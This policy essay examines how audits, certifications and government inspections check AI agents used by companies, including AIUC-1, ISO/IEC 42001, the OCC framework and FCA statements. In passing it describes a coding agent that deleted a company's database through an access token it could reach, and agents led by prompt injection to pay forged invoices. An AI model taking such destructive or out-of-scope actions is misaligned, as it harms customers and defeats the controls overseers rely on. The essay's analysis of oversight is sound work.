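Certifiers themselves need recognition from accreditation bodies. BSI, a British certification company, advertises accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB in the US, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the UK.

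At the insurer, an auditor would ask who is responsible for the claims agent, how managers assessed the risk to customers and how they handle complaints. The insurer could answer these questions well and still have an agent that pays forged invoices. Suppose its policy requires a yearly attack test, 8% of attacks succeed in the latest test, and a senior manager accepts that risk in writing. The auditor might question the manager's judgement, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the insurer could still get its certificate.

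Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as focused on governance of the whole organisation. In an earlier announcement, Sensiba said more bluntly that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how severely the agent fails without them. Sensiba profits from selling AIUC-1 certification, which is meant to fill this gap. However, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who is critical of AIUC-1, describes the same limit in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

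Good management still matters, because a test result becomes outdated when the vendor changes the model. An insurer with a working process will notice the change and test again. An auditor can treat the certificate as evidence that the process exists, then ask for the tests done under that process. If there are none from the past year, the insurer probably isn't following it.

### NIST's guidance

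NIST, the US federal standards agency, publishes guidance on AI risk but does not certify anyone against it. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the claims agent, mapping means working out whom the agent could harm and how, and measuring means finding out how often it does. Managing means deciding what to do about each risk, and governing means deciding who is responsible for the other three functions. The framework is so general that a hospital and a bank can both use it, but for the same reason it has no pass mark. Zeltser notes that it offers no direct route to certification. A company that claims to be "aligned with NIST" has usually assessed itself.

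NIST is also writing a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, IR 8596, on 16 December. The draft has three focus areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI in cyber defence) and Thwart (defending against attackers who use AI). Deployers will mostly need Secure, which covers organisations that integrate AI into their operations. One of its examples is a customer service organisation, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

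The profile isn't finished. NIST closed comments on 30 January 2026, held three working sessions in April and May, and planned to release a fuller "initial public draft" during the year. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and had only the preliminary draft. The page has replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, but the draft keeps its original title. A deployer can use the draft as a checklist, but writing it into a long contract would be unwise.

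### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government published its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. In April, ETSI (2025), a European standards body, issued a technical specification with 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. A revised version became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the UK code and to earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, and techUK expects the code to be updated to match the standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

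EN 304 223, whose full title is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), suits deployers better than most frameworks because it assigns duties by role. A "system operator" is an organisation that embeds or deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure, or does this for others under contract. Both the insurer and its vendor could be system operators. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Among other things, system operators shall:

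- keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them
- give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess the risk of those permissions
- carry out due diligence on outside components and providers
- test the system before deployment, with support from the developer
- log what the system and its users do
- write, test and maintain plans for incidents and for recovery
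- securely delete the relevant data and settings when they retire a system.

An auditor could build much of the insurer's audit from this list, but some of the most useful provisions are only recommendations. ETSI recommends that operators use independent security testers, so the insurer could conform without ever letting an outsider test the claims agent. ETSI also recommends that operators analyse their logs and make sure they can restore a known good state. Its recommendation to treat a major update as a new model and test it again applies to developers, not operators.

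The standard does not define AI agents and has no provision on the ability to halt one quickly. It also covers only security, so if the claims agent refuses valid claims without having been attacked, the insurer may still meet every requirement.

Although the standard uses the word "shall", it binds only organisations that claim to conform to it or have agreed to do so in a contract. Outsiders need an agreed method for checking such a claim, but ETSI's specification for this, TS 104 216, was still in development when techUK wrote about the standard in January 2026. The same month, ETSI (2026) announced another specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuous assessment. ETSI argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing, a criticism that applies to most existing certificates.

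### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, which fall into six domains:

- **Security** concerns attacks such as prompt injection, and actions the agent has no authority to take.
- **Safety** concerns harmful output.
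- **Reliability** concerns invented answers and faulty use of tools.
- **Accountability** concerns logs, responsibility for failures and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Data and privacy** concerns leaks and the use of customers' data.
- **Society** concerns misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or other large-scale harm.

According to Sensiba, certification begins with a definition of the product or agent to be assessed. The auditor then reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, as well as the company's policies, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. Schellman (2026), the first auditor that AIUC authorised, says that the test scenarios come from real incidents. Schellman collects the evidence and writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

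In *What is AIUC-1?*, an article for Schellman, Sigman (2026) estimates that the process takes four to eight weeks. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, suggests five to ten weeks for a company that already has AI governance in place.

Quarterly tests have an advantage over an annual audit of documents. If the vendor changes its model the day after a test, customers may use an untested version for three months, rather than twelve with yearly tests. The number of prompts also helps, but prompts adapted from a smaller number of known incidents are not independent trials, so the tests are better evidence about known attacks than about new ones.

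Some controls also don't involve a test. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. In CompliancePoint's list of controls, a company may "implement or document" its guardrails against catastrophic misuse. The society domain matters little for a claims agent, but a buyer who sees one certificate for all six domains might assume that AIUC tested them equally.

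Most certified companies sell agents or services to others. KPMG, which has a certificate for one of its agents, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Cursor made the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Whether Cursor was certified before or after the deletion, no test of its agent could have covered the permissions on an access token that the agent could reach at PocketOS. A deployer that buys a certified agent learns something about the agent, but still has to check everything it connects the agent to.

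In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive and independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for people choosing software, describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. The combination makes sense, since a SOC 2 report covers the vendor's general controls but not the risks specific to agents. It could also bring far more accountants, who are bound by licensing and ethics rules, into AI assurance. But accountants aren't trained to attack language models, and under AIUC's existing scheme AIUC does that testing itself.

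### The criticism of AIUC's incentives

AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The other schemes divide these jobs among more organisations.

| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who gathers evidence | Who issues the result | Who vets the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | International standards bodies | A certification body | The same certification body | An accreditation body such as UKAS |
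| SOC 2 | AICPA | A CPA firm | The same CPA firm | State licensing boards and other CPA firms, through peer review |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | An auditor, and AIUC for the technical tests | AIUC | AIUC |

Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the most consequential concern about AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC makes the standard or the tests easier, more agents pass, and AIUC can sell more certificates and insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated. The vendor also chooses its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing the next contract to a more lenient one, although this is also true of SOC 2.

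AIUC also helps its customers pass. According to Sigman, AIUC's own team looks for gaps in a company's controls and helps fix them. This may well make the agent safer, but it also means that AIUC later judges fixes it advised on. Financial auditors have rules to limit this kind of self-review because people tend to approve of their own work.

Some other companies in this market have several roles too. KPMG holds a certificate and is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani also spoke of a "broader assurance relationship" with the firm. Fieldguide sells a software platform to auditors, including for AIUC-1 audits, and its own agents are certified under AIUC-1 (Fieldguide, 2026). Much of the praise for AIUC-1 therefore comes from companies with a stake in it, though this doesn't prove that any certificate is undeserved.

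AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would bear the losses when a certified agent fails. This is a serious answer, since an ordinary certifier keeps its fee even if its client has a disaster the next day.

The strength of the counter-incentive depends on the sums involved. Suppose AIUC earns £40,000 a year from a weak agent that a stricter test would have failed, and that the weakness adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of an insured loss. If the loss is £10 million, the extra expected cost is £200,000 a year, and AIUC does better by failing the agent. For a £1 million loss, the extra cost falls to £20,000, and AIUC makes money by passing it. These figures assume that AIUC insures the agent and keeps the whole risk. If it insured only one in ten of the agents it certified, even a £10 million loss would add an average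 expected cost of just £20,000 a year per certificate. An insurer that passes much of its risk on to other insurers also has less to lose.

Some harm never becomes an insured loss. A customer who is wrongly denied a £200 claim may give up, and then no insurer pays anything. The founders' argument therefore works best for large data leaks and mistaken payments, where someone is likely to demand compensation, and worst for small errors that affect thousands of people. AIUC could answer some of the criticism by publishing how many agents fail its tests and how often certified agents lead to claims, or by letting an independent body accredit its auditors.

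### Assurance for a single product

The NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing programme assesses individual products. Assessors examine how a company designs, builds, deploys and maintains a product, and judge the evidence for a set of claims about its security. This method, called Principles Based Assurance, has no fixed checklist. Private test facilities approved by the NCSC, including NCC Group, carry out the assessments.

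NCC Group used this method to assess FIOR's gateway for AI agents. According to Biometric Update, the 72 claims covered secure development, the build environment, distribution, vulnerability handling, support, usability, data protection and logging. The assessors worked from evidence that FIOR supplied. They found no unmet claims but had one doubt, and they recommended that FIOR finish its accessibility testing to resolve it. FIOR's founder said the process took less than six months.

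The result is an assessment report, and FIOR may label the product "Cyber Resilience Assessed", but neither is a certification. The report is arguably more useful than a certificate because it shows a buyer which claims the assessors doubted, while a certificate usually shows only that the product passed.

If the insurer bought the gateway, the assessment would be some evidence that an attacker could not easily take it over, but not that it catches every forbidden payment. The assessment also could not cover the rules that the insurer writes. If an employee set the payment limit to £5,000 instead of £500, even a perfectly secure gateway would enforce the wrong limit. FIOR must have later versions reassessed, so an insurer that installs updates promptly will soon be running software that the report does not cover.

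### Which steps of a deployer audit the frameworks cover

The labels in the table show how a framework covers a step of the audit. "General" means the framework covers the step for ordinary IT but not the problems specific to AI. "Process" means the auditor checks how the organisation manages the matter, not how well the agent performs. "Rule" means a written requirement on deployers. "Agent" means the check covers a supplier's agent but not the customer's own systems or staff.

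| Step of the audit | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 304 223 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every AI system | General | General | Process | Rule | No |
| Identities and permissions | General | General | No | Rule | Agent |
| Data, suppliers and model versions | General | General | Process | Rule | Agent |
| Resistance to hostile input | No | No | Process | Rule | Agent |
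| Human approval | No | No | Process | Rule, where approval is a risk control | Agent |
| Logs, shutdown and incident response | General | General | Process | Rule, except shutdown | Agent |
| Re-testing after changes | General | General | Process | Recommendation to developers | Agent, each quarter |
| Errors that harm customers | No | Optional, as processing integrity | Process | No | Agent |

NIST's guidance touches on most of these steps but does not lead to an independent result. An NCSC-style assessment covers the security of a single version of one product and may help with the supplier step.

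All the certificates omit several of the most informative checks at the insurer. None requires an auditor to search for chatbots that staff use on personal accounts. An ISO auditor can compare the official register with some of the systems in use, but will usually begin with the register the insurer provides. The certificates also don't require anyone to add twenty faulty claims to the approval queue and count how many the handlers stop, run a Sunday evening drill to see who can halt the agent, or ask experienced handlers to decide a sample of real claims again. An auditor may do some of these things during an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit, but the insurer can obtain its certificates without them.

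The connection between the vendor's agent and the insurer's own systems is another weak point. AIUC may have tested the agent thoroughly, and an ISO auditor may have reviewed the insurer's access rules, but neither may have checked what this agent can do with this payment account. PocketOS lost its data through a connection of this kind.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* cover part of the gap and are among the few audit instructions written for deployers. An auditor following them confirms that vendor contracts include audit requirements, that policies set out which duties belong to the cloud provider, and that the organisation regularly verifies where its AI data is located. The auditor also examines how the organisation monitors employees' use of cloud AI tools, for instance through usage logs. This might reveal some unapproved chatbots, but not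 one that a handler uses on their own phone.

### How a true certificate can mislead

Suppose the insurer's vendor displays four genuine badges on its website, from which a purchasing manager can learn almost nothing about the agent that will pay claims. The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the office where the vendor writes its software, but not the support centre whose staff can read customers' letters. The SOC 2 Type II report covers January to June, but the vendor launched the claims agent in August. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the team behind an older product that summarises documents. The AIUC-1 certificate is for an agent that answers policyholders' questions and has no access to payments.

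Nobody in this example has lied. Companies often have good reasons to certify one part of the business at a time, mainly cost, and Sigman says that AIUC-1 scoping starts with the agents that carry the highest risk. But the organisation under audit has a lot of freedom over what the audit covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit, along with its tools, data flows and setting. In AI assurance more broadly, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the company responsible for the system may choose the period that the report covers and, where no suitable criteria exist, select the criteria.

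Criteria should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable, according to the same article. Completeness is the hardest for an outsider to judge, because a list of sensible criteria does not show which others the company left out.

The evidence in a SOC 2 report can also be out of date. If the report's period ends on 30 June and the next annual report arrives in September of the following year, the insurer will be relying on evidence more than 14 months old by then. Suppliers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The supplier writes this letter itself and no auditor checks it, but a buyer may give it the same weight as the report.

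The insurer can learn most of this by reading the underlying documents. For ISO certificates, it should ask for the scope statement and, for ISO/IEC 27001, the statement of applicability. For SOC 2, it needs the full report, including the period covered, the exceptions, the excluded suppliers and the controls that customers must run. For AIUC-1, Zeltser advises buyers to identify the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results. He warns that if the scope is described only as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

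## The case for inspection by government

A vendor can choose which agent to submit for a certificate, and a customer who dislikes the choice can only ask for more documents or buy elsewhere. A government inspector can demand records and decide where to look. Supporters of public inspection think this power matters more than the quality of any standard. They base their case on who gets hurt, who can force a deployer to change, and who pays the inspector.

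### Why the state

Most of the rental firms' customers who came to collect cars after PocketOS's agent deleted its database had probably never heard of PocketOS. They had no contract with it and no say in how it ran its agent. Patients are in much the same position when a hospital buys note-taking software.

A deployer that spends only to protect itself will spend too little on protecting other people. If a control costs £300,000 a year and prevents expected annual losses of £100,000 to the deployer and £500,000 to other people, it is worth having, but the deployer saves £200,000 a year by going without it. Lawsuits could shift the £500,000 to the deployer, but few people sue over a loss as small as a missed rental car.

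Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found similar reasoning behind security rules in other industries. Their study for RAND, a US research organisation, is about AI developers but draws on seven US compliance regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. The overseers set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. For example, more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a regulated chemical site, and a theft or explosion there could hurt them far more than the owner.

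A private auditor who meets resistance can refuse to sign the report. The deployer may lose a sale, but its AI agent keeps running. An inspector with legal powers can order a fix, fine the firm and in some sectors take away its licence. For years, the US electricity industry relied on a voluntary regime run by an industry group called NERC, but Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow its standards. NERC itself asked for legal backing, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise companies.

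The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, both get most of their income from fees paid by the firms they supervise. But the fees are compulsory, and a firm can't dismiss its examiner after a bad report. A US bank can change its main supervisor by swapping its national charter for a state one, though this takes much longer than hiring a more lenient auditor.

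### How US bank examiners look at AI

Finance is a good example of government inspection because examiners already visit banks and many banks now deploy agents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the US executive branch's new name for AI and doesn't imply that banks are running superhuman systems. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the document as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

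The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. A few components appear in two pillars. The last column gives example questions for a bank whose agent makes payments.

| Pillar | Components | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which payments may the agent make, and from which accounts? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What could a wrong payment cost, and could the bank get it back? |
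| Control | Human approval and monitoring, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops the agent from paying an account named in a hostile email? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human approval and monitoring, performance monitoring, reporting | Which executive answers for the agent? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can the bank still make payments with the agent switched off? |
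| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that the payment limit still works after a model update? |

The amount of control should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Examiners can sort uses into four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors they consider: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the output is, and where the system came from.

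Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 1 is the most critical and Tier 4 the least. Payment bots that act alone and instant credit decisions are at the top, and internal tools that never touch customer data are at the bottom, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The tiers have no scoring formula or fixed set of controls, so two examiners could reasonably disagree about the same agent. But the tiers do work well for the common problem of a bank giving an existing agent access to customers' accounts, which raises the agent's risk even though the model hasn't changed.

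The OCC also wants the bank to define an agent's purpose in testable terms. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC as saying that activity outside that purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". This is stricter than waiting for a loss, because if an agent exceeds its authority but happens to pay the right person, its limits have still failed.

The OCC distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and a person "on the loop", who watches an agent work and can step in. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that both need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system is doing, so just clicking a button isn't enough. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*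 (2026) adds that a high volume of approvals, or too little time to intervene, may undermine the oversight. An examiner should therefore ask for the approval times as well as the policy.

Examiners may also ask a bank how much it knows about its vendors' AI. National Law Review lists several of the relevant points:

- which of the bank's systems and data the vendor's agents can reach
- whether the bank can see what those agents do
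- who is responsible under the contract when a model makes an error and a customer loses money
- whether the vendor must give notice before it changes the model or adds AI features
- whether the bank may monitor, test, restrict or end its use of the system.

The vendor may rely on a developer that has no contract with the bank. Greenberg Traurig notes that the bank is still accountable, even though it may be unable to inspect what the developer does.

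The framework is detailed, but it does not oblige banks to do anything new. Steptoe reports that, according to the OCC, it contains no enforceable standards and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Much of the text describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Existing law still applies, and a bank that ignored the examiners' likely questions would be taking a risk, but an examiner can't cite a breach of the framework itself.

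It did at least fill a gap. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of models. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excluded generative and agentic AI because they were "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks would face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that the guidance left bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. General guidance on vendors and cybersecurity still applied, but for more than six months examiners had no federal framework for generative and agentic AI.

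### What an examiner can order a bank to fix

An examiner who finds a badly controlled agent can issue a "matter requiring attention", which obliges the bank to correct the problem. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed the grounds for issuing one. The examiner can now do so only if the bank has broken a banking-related law, or if its practice is imprudent and reasonably likely to cause material harm to its finances or to the deposit insurance fund (National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*). For lesser weaknesses the examiner can make an "observation", which the bank may ignore.

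A bank examiner may be able to do little about a chatbot that misquotes a fee. If 20,000 customers each lose $30, the total is $600,000, a very small sum for a bank that earns $1 billion a year. The examiner could act if the misquotes broke the law, and they well might. If the examiner found no violation, he or she could probably only make an observation, however many customers complained.

Supporters of the OCC/FDIC rule reasonably want examiners to focus on serious risks rather than missing paperwork, and Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* cites longstanding industry complaints about inconsistent and subjective findings. But the case for public inspection starts with harm to people outside the firm, and the rule mostly measures harm to the bank. Poor control of an AI agent is also likely to appear first as weak procedures, before anyone has lost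 money.

### The UK's approach to AI agents in finance

The FCA puts more weight on named individuals. On 24 November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a statement for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI in their part of the business. They and the firm remain responsible even when a third party supplies the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. If a firm breaks existing rules, the FCA can fine it, censure it publicly, prosecute, or ban individuals from regulated work.

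The home insurer with the claims agent is the kind of firm the FCA has in mind. Its head of claims would have to show how much the agent can do alone and which controls would work in real time, including under stress. She couldn't rely on the vendor's certificate alone. The risk of losing her career would give her a stronger reason to ask awkward questions than the risk of losing a badge on a website.

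The FCA also asks firms to prepare for their customers' AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or arranges credit. Requiring authorisation could bring some vendors under the FCA's direct supervision, which a bank's contract with a vendor cannot do.

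Like the OCC, the FCA is using its existing powers. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that it was not asking for new ones, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). But the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports let a regulator see problems across many firms, which a firm's own auditor usually cannot do. If an agent at one insurer nearly empties an account because of a badly designed access key, the FCA can warn every other insurer that uses the same product.

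The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, also published 12 sound practices on AI in October 2026. It has no inspectors of its own, and national authorities decide what to do with its recommendations.

### Nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

The OCC framework and the FCA statement are too new to have a track record. Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in older regimes, but they warn that public data on security is too limited for a firm conclusion about which type of regime works best.

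Nuclear inspection is the most demanding model. Operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must report performance data and any event that could compromise security. The commission then concentrates its inspections on operators with repeated or serious events. This arrangement suits an industry with few sites and potentially disastrous accidents. Few enterprises that deploy AI fit this description, but using incident reports to decide whom to inspect would also work for banks or hospitals.

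The chemical rules applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. These sites had to meet 18 broad security objectives and submit a plan for review, but they could choose their own measures. A university laboratory, for example, could control access to one building instead of fencing the whole campus. An AI regulator could likewise set a threshold based on what an agent can do, such as moving money or changing medical records, and leave most of the design to the deployer.

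Health care is probably the closest comparison, because the US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers more than a million organisations of very different sizes. In the early years the government relied mainly on these organisations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found that non-compliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The US defence department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors found that some had no multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

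These two cases are the study's best evidence for independent checks, because in both of them an outside checker found problems that the self-assessments had missed. They are weaker evidence that the checker must be a government employee. After the 2019 audits, the defence department told many contractors to hire independent assessors, which it could do because it controlled the contracts.

HIPAA also shows how understaffed government inspection can be. The investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, while complaints and incidents rose. At one audit per person per week, 50 weeks a year, those 60 people would have needed more than 300 years to visit a million organisations. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the audits were also too narrow to assess properly whether electronic records were safe.

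Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards for AI developers highest of their four options on both security and likely compliance, but also as the greatest burden on industry. These ratings are expert judgements, and they might differ for deployers, who are far more numerous and include many small businesses.

### Enterprises that have no inspector

Banks have examiners and nuclear plants need licences, but no specialist inspector regularly visits a software company like PocketOS or a furniture shop with a chatbot. This is a serious objection to relying on sector regulators. Supporters of inspection can answer it with laws that apply based on the use of AI rather than the type of business.

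The EU's AI Act is the main example. Under Article 26, a deployer of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that the input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents
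- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers before it uses such a system in the workplace, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

Public bodies, lenders and some other deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, though for banks the existing financial supervisor generally does so. A breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies. Unlike New York City's rule on hiring tools, the Act does not require deployers to commission an outside audit.

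These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Even then, the list of high-risk uses will leave out many agents. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the settlement of home insurance claims, so it probably would not cover the insurer's agent. It probably would not cover a coding agent with a key to a live database either. The categories depend mainly on what a system is for, but PocketOS's trouble came from what its agent could access. The OCC's seven factors would work better for such agents, though only banks have to discuss them with an examiner.

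In the US, Colorado enacted a similar law, its AI Act, in 2024. The original text required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, and let people appeal against adverse decisions. It mainly addressed discrimination, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Before it took effect, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and they continued to debate changes. Deployers should therefore work from the current statute, not the many summaries of the 2024 text.

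A broad law still needs people to enforce it, and no government could inspect every company with a chatbot. A practical approach is to inspect very few companies, chosen for the damage their agents could do and their record of incidents, and to add some at random so that every company knows it might be inspected. Regulators can also influence unregulated firms indirectly, through vendors that also serve banks. Mayer Brown points out that these vendors' contracts and practices may be judged against what the banks need to show examiners. If a vendor improves its logs for a bank, an unregulated customer such as a furniture shop may well get better logs too.

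Software could also help. The FCA is building AI tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its money-laundering supervision in 2028 (National Law Review's *Agentic AI*). Such tools can pick out warning signs in reports and leave supervisors more time for difficult cases. They are less useful for finding what a firm has left out, and someone will have to audit the regulator's AI agents too.

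### Rules that fall behind

Public rules can become outdated long before anyone replaces them. Reviewers found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade, and some sites considered it irrelevant by then. AI changes faster than chemical plants do. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* reports that Rathi gave as a reason not to write AI-specific rules that the technology changes "every three to six months".

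One way to keep rules from going out of date is to specify results and leave the methods open, as the chemical rules did. The OCC calls its framework a living document and plans regular updates. But Mitch and colleagues found that flexible standards give firms more room to underinvest, take more skill to check, and are hard on small organisations, some of which struggled with HIPAA's risk assessments. A standard made entirely of things a bank "could" consider also gives an examiner very little to enforce.

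A mixture of specific rules and limits on damage seems more promising, and several of the older regimes used one. A regulator could require now that every agent have its own account, that it be unable to delete its own logs, and that someone on duty be able to stop it at any hour, because these requirements are unlikely to age quickly. Defences against prompt injection are changing too fast to be written into rules, so the regulator could set an acceptable level of damage and let deployers choose how to stay below it.

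### Regulators that lose power or get too close to industry

The most worrying objection is that a government can cut back or end its own inspections. Legal authority for the chemical security programme expired in 2023, and the agency in charge could no longer enforce the rules. Bank supervision in the US has also become lighter. Redundancies, retirements and voluntary departures have reduced the number of experienced examiners, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*. Since January 2026 the OCC has dropped examination requirements for community banks unless a statute or regulation demands them. Its examiners now rely more on the banks' own reports between visits (Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks*).

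Capture is a subtler problem, in which a regulator keeps its powers but comes to share the industry's views. There is no proof of it in the OCC framework or the FCA statement, but both regulators have mixed aims. The OCC says it supports "reasonable adoption" of AI, and the UK government wants its regulators to prioritize economic growth. Rathi has said the FCA would step in for "egregious failures that are not dealt with", which could leave many ordinary failures without intervention.

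Supporters of inspection reply, correctly, that a later government can rebuild what this one has cut, but rebuilding may take years. The August rule on bank examinations is a formal regulation, which the next officials will find harder to reverse than guidance. Experienced examiners are also slow to replace. A better safeguard is to have more than one authority. State bank supervisors in the US published their own AI framework in September 2026, according to Steptoe, so a state-chartered bank may still face questions about its agents if federal examiners lose interest.

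Government inspectors are also subject to outside review. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can examine an agency's work and publish the results, and much of what is known about the failures of HIPAA audits, chemical security guidance and defence contractors comes from them. A private certifier can miss just as much, but nobody has a general duty to examine its files and publish the findings.

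## The case for leaving the checks to industry

People who would leave the checks to industry first point out that government inspectors will reach only a few of the companies that run AI agents, while a company's own staff work with its agents every day. They also argue that firms know their own systems better than any outsider could, that AI auditing is too immature to make compulsory, and that careless firms already lose customers and insurance cover. Most would accept some laws, but they object mainly to those that make companies hire outside auditors.

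### The software industry's objections

In 2024, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, argued against compulsory outside audits. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* compares AI audits with financial audits, which US law requires of public companies. Financial auditors follow settled accounting rules. They must also register with an oversight board, which inspects them, disciplines those who break its rules, and reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI auditors had no comparable standards or supervision, and BSA expected only a few of them to be able to understand complex AI systems. A company's own employees may already know the product and have the skills to assess it.

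The home insurer's staff plausibly know its claims agent better than an outsider would. The claims handlers know which invoices look wrong, and the engineers know why the payment limit changed in March. An outsider might need weeks to learn as much. But the same staff chose the limit and have targets to meet, so they also have a stronger motive than an outsider to believe that the agent works.

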